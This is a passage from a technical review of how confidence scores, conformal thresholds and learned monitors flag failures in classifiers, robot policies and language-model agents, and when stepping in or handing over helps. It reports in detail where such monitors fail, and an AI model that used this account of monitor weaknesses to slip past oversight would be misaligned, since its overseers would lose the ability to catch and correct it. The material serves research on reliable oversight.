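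These explanations fit the results, but the studies used different agents, tasks, experts and scoring, and none varied one factor at a time. YRC-Bench includes CoinRun with harder levels, and the earlier study used CoinRun with a moved coin. Testing the same agent and signals on both, and comparing each signal with random requests for help at the same rate, would be a good way to isolate the effect of the type of change.

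A signal can also help a robot decide what kind of help to request. In *REALM*, Hagenow and Shah (2025) base this choice on the shape of the robot's uncertainty. The robot samples many possible continuations of its movement. If they fall into two tight groups, such as one toward each of two cups, a person only has to pick a cup. If they spread in all directions, the person takes over the controls for a while. The method estimates how much entropy would remain after each kind of help and weighs that against the effort it would take the person. Hagenow and Shah assume that variation in the robot's policy generally calls for human input, and they note that this is wrong when the robot has simply learned several valid ways to do the task. In the earlier pillar example, the robot would ask an unnecessary question, though a quick one to answer.

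In the moved-coin case, changing the training helps more directly than any rule for when to ask for help. In the original experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent run past it in far fewer test levels. The coin's position then affected the reward, so training reinforced keeping track of it. But an engineer can only make this change after realizing that the coin might move.

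## How are these signals used to monitor systems in service?

Engineers use these signals to judge single cases, such as whether to accept a model's reading of a scan or send it to a doctor, and to watch a whole system for decline, for example after a hospital replaces its scanner. A threshold on a signal can work well for single cases if engineers set it using cases like those the system now receives. Detecting decline is harder because confidence often falls much less than accuracy, and engineers can't measure that gap without labels.

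### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose that a review costs $5, an error that gets through costs $100, and reviewers catch every error they are shown. If p is the chance that the model is right, accepting its answer costs (1 − p) × $100 on average. A review is cheaper whenever p is below

1 − (cost of a review)/(cost of an error) = 1 − 5/100 = 0.95

If reviewers catch only half the errors, each review saves half as much and the threshold drops to 0.90.

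A developer can route questions from a small language model to a larger one in the same way. If a wrong answer costs $1, a call to the larger model costs 5 cents, and that model is right 95% of the time, the call saves money on average when the small model's chance of being right is below 0.90. The larger model is probably right less often on questions that are hard for the small one, which lowers the threshold.

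The rule needs true probabilities, so miscalibration costs money. Imagine 1,000 scans with two possible labels. The model has a 99% chance of being right on 700 of them, 90% on 200 and 60% on 100. Doubling its logits makes it overconfident and halving them makes it underconfident:

| Model | Scans reviewed | Errors let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 300 | 7 | $2,200 |
| Overconfident (logits doubled) | 100 | 27 | $3,200 |
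| Underconfident (logits halved) | 1,000 | 0 | $5,000 |

The overconfident model leads to 200 fewer reviews but lets through nearly four times as many errors. The underconfident one is no better than having people check everything. All three models rank the scans identically, so an engineer with labelled scans could restore the results in the first row by moving the cut-off or temperature scaling.

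Treating every error as equally serious is often too simple. *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites* (2026) tested a classifier that identifies nine mosquito species by sound. Accepting only the most confident 5% of clips raised accuracy from 22.9% to 60.0%, but average per-species accuracy, which counts rare and common species equally, fell from 30.2% to 26.7%. Confidence was higher for common and easy species, so the threshold mostly discarded the rare ones. This result comes from a single trained network, but the same could happen in a clinic where the rare diagnosis matters most.

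A fixed threshold can also keep errors down while leaving more cases for people to handle. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about videos and abstains when its confidence is too low. When the model received fewer frames from each video, it answered 53.7% of questions instead of 63.7%, and its error rate on those it answered stayed near 9%. People would have to handle 463 of every 1,000 questions instead of 363. The abstention rate rose only modestly for such a large loss of evidence, so the paper advises against using it to detect such changes, which counting the frames would reveal directly.

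### Conformal prediction

An engineer who can't put a price on errors may prefer to fix the rate of false alarms. Conformal prediction does this with a set of past cases. For a robot, the engineer collects n successful runs, records the highest anomaly score in each, and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. If α is the false-alarm rate the engineer will accept, the threshold is the peak at position

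r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and α = 0.1, r is 46, so the threshold is the fifth-highest peak. The robot raises an alarm when its score goes above it.

If a new successful run comes from the same source as the other 50, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%. This argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. The guarantee holds for any score, even random numbers, which would catch about 10% of failures.

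A small calibration set can make an alarm miss failures. Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, use the same rule to bound errors in a robot's actions, and set the bound to infinity when r is larger than n. An alarm with an infinite threshold would never go off. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this happens with 10 runs, where r is 11. With 20 runs, r is 20, so the threshold is the highest peak in the calibration set. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) used 20 runs and a 5% rate on a real robot, and reports that a single unusual run could raise the threshold enough to make some detectors miss many failures.

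The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 20 runs, the false-alarm rate averages 4.8%, but there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the engineer's set gives a true rate above 10%.

Exchangeability rarely holds for long in service. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, changing surroundings and changes in operator behavior as reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment. Successive measurements are also correlated. Using only the peak value from each run avoids treating each time step as a separate case, but successive runs with the same worn gripper may still resemble each other.

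### Alarm thresholds that change during a run

A robot's score may normally be higher while it grasps a cup than while its arm moves through empty space. A constant threshold then has to be high enough for the grasp, which makes it too lenient the rest of the time. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use a threshold that changes with the time step t:

ζₜ = μₜ + h · σₜ

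They use 30% of the successful calibration runs to calculate μₜ, the average score at each step, and σₜ, the largest deviation from that average after removing outlying runs. For each of the remaining runs, they find the largest value of (sₜ − μₜ)/σₜ, where sₜ is the score at step t. They then choose h so that a fraction 1 − α of these values are at or below h.

Suppose the score averages 0.10 with a spread of 0.05 in free motion, and 0.30 with a spread of 0.10 during the grasp. With h = 1.8, the thresholds are 0.19 and 0.48, so a score of 0.35 sets off the alarm in free motion but not during the grasp.

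Taking the largest deviation over the whole run is essential, because a separate 5% cut-off at each of 100 steps would give every successful run 100 chances of a false alarm. If the steps were independent, more than 99% of successful runs would trigger one. Real scores are correlated, so the effect is smaller. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on OpenVLA, the robot model described earlier. With separate cut-offs, the first alarm in failed runs came after 15% of the run on average instead of 45%. But balanced accuracy (here the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm) fell from 0.744 to 0.618.

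The benefit of a moving threshold depends on the robot model. In tests by Park and colleagues on unseen tasks, it raised balanced accuracy from 0.703 to 0.892 for π0 but made no real difference for OpenVLA (0.833 against 0.834). A moving threshold also needs runs with similar timing. *VLA-FAIL* uses a constant threshold because some of its tasks vary in length.

### Do robot alarms work on new tasks?

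Park and colleagues trained their detector on a robot model's internal features, knowing only whether each run had succeeded. The training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one, so the detector has to find for itself where the failure shows. They calibrated the alarm on successful runs of familiar tasks. The table compares its balanced accuracy with that of the Mahalanobis distance:

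| Robot model and tasks | New detector, familiar tasks | New detector, unseen tasks | Mahalanobis, familiar tasks | Mahalanobis, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.670 | 0.513 |
| π0, simulated household tasks | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.788 | 0.634 |
| π0.5, VLABench simulation | 0.856 | 0.713 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 0.966 | 0.914 | 0.683 | 0.681 |
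| π0.5, real arm, kitchen objects | 0.968 | 0.972 | 0.779 | 0.630 |

For OpenVLA, the anomaly score dropped to close to the level of guessing on unseen tasks. The entropy of its action tokens was near 0.5 on both familiar and unseen tasks, so it was almost useless as an alarm.

These results average over permitted false-alarm rates of 15, 20 and 25%, which are high for a workplace. At 15%, a robot that completes 500 tasks a day could stop unnecessarily 75 times. A lower limit would catch fewer failures. Park and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability holds only approximately on unseen tasks, but found that scores from successful runs looked similar across familiar and new tasks.

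Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested how often such guarantees survive a change of task. Their monitor promises two things at once, a false-alarm rate of at most α and an early detection rate of at least β:

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

An alarm counts as early only if it comes by the time someone would have had to intervene. The method tests candidate thresholds on labelled runs and keeps those that meet both requirements. This requires recordings of failures with the time of each one marked, whereas the ordinary method needs only successful runs. If no threshold passes, the method issues no certificate.

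Both promises held in every certified experiment on familiar tasks, compared with 57 to 71% of experiments for other monitors. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm promise held in 40 to 86% of certified experiments, compared with 0 to 21% for the other monitors. This is a large improvement, but the promise can still fail in more than half of experiments, so it is not a guarantee for a new task. In the abstract, the 86% figure covers both promises, but in the paper's more detailed summary it covers only false alarms.

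Another monitor needs no failed runs for training. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fitted a linear probe that reads from π0.5's activations how much of a task remains. The alarm score is the probe's estimate minus the share that should remain at that time:

s = (estimated share remaining) − (1 − t/average length)

If successful runs last 100 steps on average, 0.40 of the task should remain at step 60. An estimate of 0.75 remaining gives a score of 0.35, which means the robot is well behind schedule.

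On unseen simulated tasks, this probe separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.900, almost the same as its 0.909 across all tasks. The AUROCs of three anomaly scores fell from 0.87–0.90 to 0.63–0.67. But part of the probe's score depends only on elapsed time. At step 150, the expected share remaining is −0.5, so the score is 0.5 even if the probe estimates that the task is finished. This may help explain why the probe works on new tasks, since failed runs tend to last longer.

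The AUROC also ignores when the alarm comes. With thresholds that give false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the monitors caught these shares of failures in simulation (unseen tasks were not tested separately):

| Monitor | By halfway | By three quarters | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, judging each step separately | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, using the run so far | 37% | 59% | 72% |
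| Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter video model | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned on these tasks | 34% | 62% | 72% |

An alarm at the end of a run is of little use because the robot has already run out of time. The monitor that did best when judged at the end, the first version of SAFE, had caught almost no failures by halfway through. Results for individual tasks are also unreliable. For pouring coffee beans with a real arm, the progress probe had an AUROC of 0.26 when trained on all tasks and 0.84 when that task was left out of training. Training on a task is unlikely to make a probe so much worse at it, and there were only 20 runs per task, so the difference may be mostly noise.

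Liu and colleagues' monitor combines two alarms, one based on the current camera image and the other on a prediction of the result of the robot's next action. Each alarm's threshold was set to allow a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. In one test with OpenVLA, the two together caught 62 of 75 failures but gave false alarms on 21 of 75 successful runs, or 28%. Separately, they gave 14 and 13 false alarms. The guarantee applies to each alarm separately, so the combined rate can reach 30% even when both meet their targets. Allowing each alarm 7.5% would keep the combined rate within 15%, but the monitor would catch fewer failures. With π0, the same procedure caught 51 of 60 failures and gave only three false alarms in 90 successful runs.

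On unseen tasks, the monitor's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 0.677, even though Liu and colleagues set the thresholds on successful runs of those same tasks. As with policy entropy, resetting the threshold does not improve the ranking.

A monitor can also stop working when the robot's model changes. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on one robot model's runs and tested it on another's. When they trained it on π0.5 and tested it on ACT, a simpler model, its balanced accuracy was 0.82. When they trained it on ACT and tested it on π0.5, its balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely better than guessing. They suggest that π0.5 often recovers from mistakes that a detector trained on ACT classifies as failures. An operator who installs a better robot model may therefore get more false alarms.

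The detector also did worse on longer tasks, with a balanced accuracy of 0.94 on simulated tasks averaging 253 steps and 0.78 on tasks averaging 8,557 steps. Both figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues reported the best of several false-alarm settings for each benchmark.

Results vary with the kind of novelty, even within one family of tasks. When Lyu and colleagues combined a Mahalanobis distance with their score for the robot's actions, the AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.970 for new objects but only 0.581 for new spatial arrangements. The distance alone worked well at the edge of a real robot's workspace, where pausing the robot reduced emergency stops from 20 in 20 trials to 4 in 20.

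### What an alarm means to the operator

An operator who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the robot is failing, but the false-alarm rate doesn't measure this. A rate of 5% means that 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm. Someone could easily misread it as a 95% chance that the robot is failing when an alarm goes off.

The answer depends on how common failures are. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and gives false alarms on 5% of successful runs. If half of 1,000 runs fail, as in many laboratory tests, there will be 400 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 94% of alarms are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 fail, there will be 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, and only 25% are correct. The monitor hasn't changed, but the operator may reasonably start to ignore it. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore add a lower bound on the probability of failure after an alarm.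 With a share f of runs failing, the two promised rates imply a probability of at least

βf / (βf + α(1 − f))

Such a bound is only as good as the estimate of f, which can change when the robot gets a new task.

The failure rate affects how thresholds should be set. Lyu and colleagues mention choosing the threshold that maximizes the share of failures caught minus the share of successful runs flagged, which is equivalent to maximizing balanced accuracy. This method counts a missed failure as exactly as bad as a false alarm if half of all runs fail, but 49 times as bad if 2% fail. That weighting may be right for a robot carrying acid and wrong for one folding towels, so it is better to state explicitly how bad a missed failure is relative to a false alarm.

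Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure how early a warning comes. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues on OpenVLA, a monitor called FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.808, while their own had 0.770. But FIPER's correct alarms came, on average, almost half the length of a run after the failure had begun, while theirs came slightly before it. An operator who wants to prevent damage would therefore choose their monitor despite its lower score. The times are approximate because a language model marked when each failure began.

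### Estimating accuracy without labels

Ideally, an engineer would check a system's overall accuracy every month by comparing its answers with the correct labels, but these often arrive late or never. Researchers therefore try to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs. The simplest estimate is average confidence, which should match accuracy if the model is calibrated.

In 2022, Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed an alternative, average thresholded confidence, that does not need calibrated probabilities. The engineer takes labelled cases from before release and sets a threshold so that the share of cases with confidence below it equals the model's error rate. If the model was wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and 100 cases had a confidence below 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If 780 of 1,000 new cases are above 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 78%. Doubling all the logits would shift the scores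 and the threshold together, leaving the estimate unchanged.

Both methods assume that confidence falls when accuracy does. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that detectors tend to become overconfident when radar echoes change, so average confidence overstates their accuracy. For the ResNet that Su and colleagues tested on new subtypes, average confidence would have given an accuracy estimate of 82%, when the true accuracy was 61%.

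The same thing can happen gradually. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) follows a model trained once on Telegram data from January and used unchanged for the next four months:

| Month | Average confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| January | 78.8% | 86.6% |
| February | 76.8% | 76.0% |
| March | 75.3% | 72.5% |
| April | 75.8% | 69.1% |
| May | 75.8% | 65.4% |

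In January the model was underconfident. An engineer who corrected for this by adding 7.8 points to its average confidence would have estimated an accuracy of 83.6% in May, more than 18 points too high. Between March and May, confidence rose slightly while accuracy fell by another 7 points. The confidence of a model trained on Reddit data from 2019 did fall almost every year as its errors increased, but by less than 3 points in total, while its accuracy dropped by 19. An engineer tracking average confidence might have noticed that something had changed, but not how serious it was.

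No formula applied to unlabelled cases can solve this in general, because the correct answers can change while the cases look the same, as with the hidden inheritances in Ray's income data. Any estimate made without labels depends on an assumption about which kinds of change can occur.

An overall estimate can also miss a decline in a small group. If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill and the model's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy drops by only 2 points. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that existing confidence-based methods handle such unbalanced medical data poorly. Its method combines several confidence scores and gave the most accurate estimates in the paper's comparison.

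Some monitors are designed to detect only harmful changes, not to estimate accuracy. D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), uses disagreement between models and is meant not to flag shifts that leave performance intact. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, and its detection rate varied noticeably between repeated runs.

Labelling a sample of cases is more dependable. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published principles for machine learning in medical devices that include monitoring deployed models. Where a threshold rule sends only low-confidence cases to reviewers, the labelled sample also has to include accepted cases chosen at random. Otherwise, if the model becomes confidently wrong, reviewers won't see its errors.

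Checking 200 such cases a month would measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 4 percentage points, which is probably enough to notice a fall as large as the one on Telegram between January and February. The same check is much less useful for the scans in the first example, where the calibrated model is wrong on only 1% of accepted cases. A sample of 200 would contain two errors on average, and finding four could easily be chance.

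## If a monitor predicts failure well, does stepping in help?

Stepping in often does not help, even when the monitor predicts failure well. It can spoil a run that would have succeeded, and it may not save one that is failing. A failure score estimates what will happen if the agent continues, but the decision also depends on what would happen if someone stepped in. The score alone can be enough to decide on when stepping in nearly always works or when stopping a run does little harm.

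### A critic that lowered success rates

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic that monitors an agent and predicts whether its run will fail. On held-out tasks, the critic had an AUROC of 0.936. When the critic's predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.6, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could do this up to three times per task.

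The table shows success rates with the uncorrected critic. HotpotQA questions require facts from several pages, and ALFWorld is a text game of household tasks.

| Agent and task set | Alone | Undoing the action | Adding a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7, HotpotQA | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotpotQA | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
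| GLM-4.7, ALFWorld | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, ALFWorld | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Undoing actions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's HotpotQA score by 26 percentage points, so it must have failed at least 41% of the questions it could answer without intervention. All the losses came from questions that the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one case, an agent immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic intervened. The agent then started searching, which triggered another alarm, and it ran out of steps without answering. The share of questions that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

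Better timing would have recovered only part of the lost success rate. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, undoing actions at random steps, as often as the critic did, gave a success rate of 49%. The critic's timing gave 51%, and allowing interventions only after the fifth step gave 53%. No threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 brought the rate back to 57%. Even with perfect foresight, intervening only on tasks the agent would otherwise fail would have raised success by just 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents.

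### When rescues outnumber disruptions

Suppose an agent working alone fails a share p of its tasks. Stepping in rescues a share r of those failures and disrupts a share d of the successes. The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive when pr is larger than d − pd, or p(r + d) larger than d. Stepping in therefore helps only if

p > d/(r + d)

If stepping in disrupts successful runs at the same rate as it rescues failing ones, it raises the overall success rate only when the agent would otherwise fail more than half its tasks.

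Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these shares in a small pilot. They ran Qwen3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, where it failed 89% of the time. Stepping in rescued 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes, so the threshold was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The failure rate was above this threshold, and the formula gives a gain of 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047.

The pilot's gain of 4.7 points doesn't test the condition, because the formula only rearranges the pilot's own results. The full set of 202 tasks does test it. There, undoing actions raised success by 2.1 points and adding a warning raised it by 2.8. The pilot correctly predicted a gain but overestimated it. Qwen3-8B failed 94% of the full set, so the pilot's values of r and d implied a gain of about 8 points. The pilot's estimate of d is very rough, because 50 tasks with an 11% success rate give only about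 five successes per run.

Chance also affects r and d, because an agent can fail a task once and solve it the next time without help. Always picking the better of two unaided runs would have raised Qwen3-8B's success on HotpotQA from 57% to 68%, so a second run alone would "rescue" about a quarter of the failures. Vasudev and colleagues started each pair of runs from the same conditions, which may not remove all of this variation. If stepping in had no effect, chance would rescue and disrupt equal numbers of tasks, and the computed threshold would equal the failure rate. A threshold from one set of tasks may therefore not apply to another with a different failure rate. Running the agent twice without help would show how much of r and d is due to chance.

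Agents also often correct their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in recorded runs of desktop and web tasks, and the agents fixed 725 of them unaided. The median time to recovery was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one recovery took 78. An alarm at the moment of an error would often interrupt an agent that was about to recover. Duan and colleagues did not test interventions, so they could not measure how many of these runs an interruption would have spoiled. Their best method was 74 to 77% accurate at predicting which errors the agent would fix.

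### Trying each action from the same state

Ordinary records show only the result of the action taken. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) also test the alternatives. They restart an ALFWorld game, repeat the agent's recorded actions up to a chosen step, and check that the replay matches the original. From that state they play out three options: the agent continues, an expert planner takes over, or the run ends. Success is worth 1 and failure −1, minus 0.01 per step and 0.05 for calling the expert. Ending the run is worth 0.

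A rule based only on the failure score must treat two states with the same score alike, even when the best action differs. Suppose two states both have a failure probability of 0.82. Ignoring step costs, continuing is worth 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 in each. In one state, the expert would almost certainly succeed, so calling the expert is worth nearly 0.95. In the other, the agent has made a mistake that nobody can undo, so calling the expert is worth −1.05 and quitting is best.

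In the replayed games, among states with a failure score above 0.7, the best action was to call the expert in 46% of cases and to quit in 48%. The two kinds of state were mixed across the whole range of scores, so raising the cut-off would not have separated them.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same kind of model, on the same 26 features of the run so far, to predict different things. In each case they chose two cut-offs on validation data to divide the predictions among the three actions. They measured regret, the average difference in value between the best action in hindsight and the chosen one:

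| What the model learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, states spread over whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure if the agent continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Value of the expert minus value of continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Value of the expert | 0.094 | 0.098 |

Only the training target changed, so the drop from 0.51 to 0.09 is good evidence that the failure score was the wrong target here. The difference between the value of continuing and the expert's value did slightly worse than the expert's value alone, probably because it doesn't show when to quit. For example, if continuing is worth −1.2 and the expert −1.05, the expert is better than continuing, but quitting is better than both.

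The result depends on having a capable expert. When Zhang and colleagues cut the planner off after two or three steps, models trained to predict only the planner's value did worse on average than models trained to predict failure. Predicting the values of both continuing and intervening still reduced regret.

### Why recalibration didn't improve decisions

Recalibrating one signal did not improve the decisions based on it. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but after Zhang and colleagues chose new thresholds, regret was still 0.318.

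Platt scaling changes the values of the scores but keeps their order. Suppose four states have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and recalibration turns these into 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.75 on the old scores selects the last two states, and so does a threshold of 0.4 on the new ones. In general, if T is a strictly increasing function, then

T(s) > T(t) exactly when s > t

so every threshold t on the old scores has a counterpart T(t) on the new ones that selects the same states. Someone free to choose the threshold gains no new options from recalibration.

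Calibration still matters when someone sets the threshold in advance from costs, as in the earlier example of reviewing scans. But a correction can do harm if it maps different scores to the same value. Isotonic regression does this because it fits a step function instead of a smooth curve, and it raised the failure score's regret from 0.358 to 0.462.

### A live test, and tasks with little to gain

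The replayed games used a planner with full access to the environment. In a live test on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5.4, which took over from a much smaller model:

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Success | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 24% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | −0.391 |
| Hand over or quit by failure score | 48% | 37% | −0.146 |
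| Choose by features, trained on the outcomes of each action | 35% | 45% | 0.020 |
| Quit after the first step | 0% | 0% | −0.010 |

The policy trained on outcomes handed over less often than the one using the failure score and solved more tasks. But if a failure counts against a policy as much as a success counts for it, the outcome-trained policy did barely better than quitting every task immediately. The test also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from handing over the right tasks and how much from quitting or continuing at the right times.

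The gains were smaller elsewhere. On ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments, training on outcomes lowered regret from 0.245 to 0.169. Regret fell only from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, where the difference is within the noise. In these two tests, the help was the same model answering again with a tool, so asking for it often gained little. When Zhang and colleagues instead supplied answers that were always right, the advantage grew from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA.

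### Hard tasks and bad runs

A monitor can have a high AUROC without detecting anything about the run in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent attempted two software issues ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a score assigns every run of the first issue a 0.1 chance of failure and every run of the second 0.9, using no information from the runs themselves. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed and a successful run, the score ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, and 18 are ties. Its AUROC is 0.90, even though it gives failed and successful runs of the same issue the same score.

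Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the usual AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = w · AUROC(same task) + (1 − w) · AUROC(different tasks)

where w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task. In the example w is 0.18. In the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, it was below 0.0007, so success at the same-task comparison hardly affected the total. The same-task figure is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to stop a run. These are results from both studies:

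| Predictor | All runs together | Same task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of other attempts at the task, coding | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First five turns of the run, coding | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns of the run, coding | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Hidden states after four tokens, mathematics | 0.849 | 0.496 |

The predictor in the first row needs earlier attempts at the same task, which a new task doesn't have. A predictor that used only the issue's text and the software project's name reached 0.598 on the same coding runs. The last row is Bulut's reconstruction of a published probe that seemed to predict success almost from the start of an answer. This doesn't rule out using such a probe to decide which questions to send to a person, since a question's difficulty matters for that decision.

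The signal within a task was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents. Among 17 models, the same-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest, though the models differed in more than ability. Robots may also be an exception, because the probe described earlier, which used frozen robot models, usually ranked a successful run above a failed run of the same task.

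Shi and Assunção (2026) explain in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that the best response to a failure depends on its cause. If the issue is too hard, it is best to stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one should take over. Starting again makes sense only if this attempt happened to go wrong. For example, if a model solves easy issues 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and both kinds are equally common, a difficulty score that flags the hard issues catches 90% of the failures. But retrying those issues works only 10% of the time, compared with 90% for the failures on easy issues that the score misses.

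Real predictors behaved much like this score. On runs by seven recent models, the share of other models that failed an issue predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors based on the run itself reached about 0.62. Adding the run-based scores to issue difficulty and model identity barely changed the AUROC. These predictors were mostly simple text models, so a better one might extract more from the runs.

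In a separate set of repeated runs, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between attempts by the same model at the same issue. Restarting could therefore fix many failures, if a monitor could identify them.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also used recorded runs to estimate how good a monitor must be for early stopping to help an agent solve more tasks with a fixed number of tokens. On one collection, the required same-task AUROC was about 0.84 with a large budget and 0.93 with a smaller one. Early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. Using difficulty to choose which tasks to attempt was much more effective. With 2 million tokens, the agent solved 162 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. The comparison assumed that the average number of tokens each task uses was already known, so someone starting with new tasks would gain less.

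### Robot alarms and the cost of a reset

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) replayed simulated robot runs from saved points 128,340 times. In one setting, a version of OpenVLA failed 66 times. Only 14 of those failures had a saved point from which the robot, left to continue, had an estimated chance of success of at least one half. That number rose to 34 when the researchers added a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, may release its grip, retracts and tries again. In the other 32, neither response would have been likely to work, however early the alarm came. With a deliberately weakened robot, however, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 of 87.

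An alarm can still save time by ending a hopeless run. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the false alarms, and the break-even rate is

p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failure)/(cost of a false alarm)

where p is again the failure rate and a missed failure counts as a saving of zero. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure costs in resets and assume that the time for a typical successful run costs a tenth of a reset. They tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has stopped moving for too long. In 1,000 runs with a failure rate of 13.7%, it would catch 121 of 137 failures. On average it stops them 87 steps before they would time out, which saves about 0.09 resets each, or 11 in total. A false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to start again. The monitor can therefore afford only nine false alarms in 863 successful runs, or 1%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, which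 means about 63.

In the two main settings, even if a detector caught every failure at the first step, stepping in would stop being worthwhile once false alarms exceeded 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. The real monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons on five common measures of detection and timing, but none of the 15 combinations of monitor and test set had a clearly lower total cost than never stepping in.

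The weights given to run time and resets are assumed, not measured in a workplace. The arm-movement monitor still lost when a typical run's time counted as half a reset. The simulations also leave out damage, since every failure was a robot running out of time. If an alarm prevents a robot from crushing a glass, it saves much more, and the monitor can be worth using even with more false alarms.

The benefit of stepping in also depends on what the alarm triggers. Starting the scripted recovery instead of a full reset reduced the monitors' overhead by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to show a benefit in the main settings. Where failures were more common, a detector modeled on SAFE did better than never stepping in on three of six test sets. The largest improvement, 0.043 resets per completed task, came at a failure rate of 34%.

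### When a failure score is enough

If the expert always succeeds, the failure probability contains all the information the decision needs. In the GSM8K test with answers that were always right, asking for help was worth 1 minus a cost of 0.1. A wrong answer cost 0.5, so continuing was worth (1 − p) − 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p. Help is better when

0.9 > 1 − 1.5p, or p > 1/15

Any state with more than a 6.7% chance of failure should therefore get help, and quitting is never best. Sending a scan to a radiologist comes close to this case, since a review is unlikely to spoil a correct reading and radiologists catch many of the errors. The threshold rules in the previous section rely on this, and would be less suitable if reviewers did worst on the scans that are hardest for the model.

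Stopping runs that are likely to fail can also be useful when the user mainly wants to save money, even if it doesn't rescue any of them. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor built from simple rules, which can combine signs such as a failed tool call and a repeated action. They applied it to a coding agent with 8 billion parameters that solved 18.3% of its issues. Stopping the flagged runs saved 34% of the tokens and raised the share of correct results among the remaining runs to 21.6%. For saving tokens, it doesn't matter whether the monitor detects a bad run or only a hard issue, since both waste them.

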